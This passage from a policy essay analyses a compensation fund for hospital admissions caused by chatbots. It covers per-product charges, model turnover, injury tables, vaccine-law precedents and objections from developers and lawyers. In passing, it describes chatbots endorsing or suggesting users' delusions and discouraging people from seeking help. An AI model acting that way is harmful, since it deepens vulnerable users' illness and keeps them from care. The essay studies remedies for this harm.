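With a flat charge, C's maker pays the same per user whether or not it fixes the chatbot, at least until the fund lowers the charge for everyone. With a charge based on the excess, the maker would save $32 million a year by preventing all 32 excess admissions. The fund therefore preserves deterrence only if it measures each product's excess separately. Those measurements would best come from holdout groups and linked hospital records, which the law could require as a condition of joining the fund.

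The fund would also have to decide how much to pay. If it gave each of the 260 patients the nuclear workers' $150,000, the total would be $39 million, which is less than the $60 million of harm. The charge would need to stay at $60 per user to give makers the right incentive, and the remaining $21 million could pay for treatment and research.

### When the model changes every year

A charge based on last year's excess can be badly out of date. In the earlier example of a model replaced on 1 July, the old model caused 10 admissions in the first half of the year and the new one caused 50 in the second. If the new model stays in use, it will cause 100 the next year, but a charge based on the previous year would cover only 60. If the maker adds a safeguard that cuts next year's admissions to 20, it will still pay for 60 that year, and its charge will not fall until the year after.

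The fund could instead collect a deposit and settle the account once the admissions for each model version are known. This would improve incentives, but the estimates would be rough. Suppose researchers compared users' admissions during the new model's half-year with the 100 admissions among a million similar non-users over the same period. The relative risk would be 1.5, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.16 to 1.93, so excess admissions could range from 21 to 72. At $1 million each, the maker could reasonably dispute tens of millions of dollars. Averaging over several years would make the estimate steadier but bring back the delay.

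Changing models also make it hard to keep an injury table current. Researchers first connected a flu vaccine with Guillain-Barré syndrome in 1976, but the vaccine injury table didn't list the syndrome for seasonal flu vaccines until 41 years later. A company might retire a chatbot model within a year or two of its release. An AI injury table should therefore list behaviour, such as endorsing a delusion or discouraging someone from getting help, instead of particular models.

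### Objections from developers and from claimants' lawyers

Developers can fairly object that fully compensating all 260 patients would cost far more than the harm, an objection they can also make to a reversed burden of proof. Limiting the total payout to the measured excess resolves this, but each patient then receives only partial compensation.

Another possible objection to a compensation fund is that careful companies would pay while others escaped. Someone who publishes a model's weights, for example, can't count the people running copies. A charge on apps that use the model would cover some of these people but miss anyone who runs it privately, so the fund would have to go without that money or collect it from the other companies.

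A third complaint is that a developer might pay the fund and then lose a lawsuit over the same admission. The vaccine programme deals with this by making people claim from it first and sharply limiting later suits against manufacturers. In *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), the US Supreme Court held that the law bars claims that a vaccine was defectively designed. But vaccines need a regulator's approval before they can be sold and most chatbots do not, so giving developers the same protection would remove much of the pressure to make chatbots safer. It would be better to deduct what the fund has paid from any later damages.

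Claimants' lawyers, by contrast, worry that the payments would be too low and stay low. The 1986 vaccine law capped compensation for pain and suffering at $250,000 and did not adjust the cap for inflation. An AI fund could avoid this by adjusting its payments for inflation from the start.

Another objection is that money from public claims often doesn't reach the injured. In 1998, American tobacco companies agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years, but the states have spent only a few percent of their tobacco money on helping people quit or stopping them from starting. New Mexico's judge reduced this risk by specifying what each part of the $567 million was for. A legislature could do the same, or reserve part of any recovery for the patients.

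Perhaps the best objection to a fund that pays claims without investigating companies is that it produces no evidence about their conduct. Lawsuits uncovered the internal documents that helped K.G.M. win her case against Meta and Google, whereas a company that only pays a charge may never have to produce any. The fund could require companies to hand over test results and incident records, but public officials may search less hard for embarrassing ones than a lawyer who is paid only for winning.

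Letting patients choose between the fund and a lawsuit would keep some of that pressure, but the patients with the most damaging transcripts would be the most likely to sue. If all 50 patients whose chatbot had suggested the delusion first left the fund, only 30 of the remaining 210 would be people the chatbot had harmed. A fund that paid in proportion to the measured excess would then have to cut its payment per patient from about $231,000 to about $143,000.
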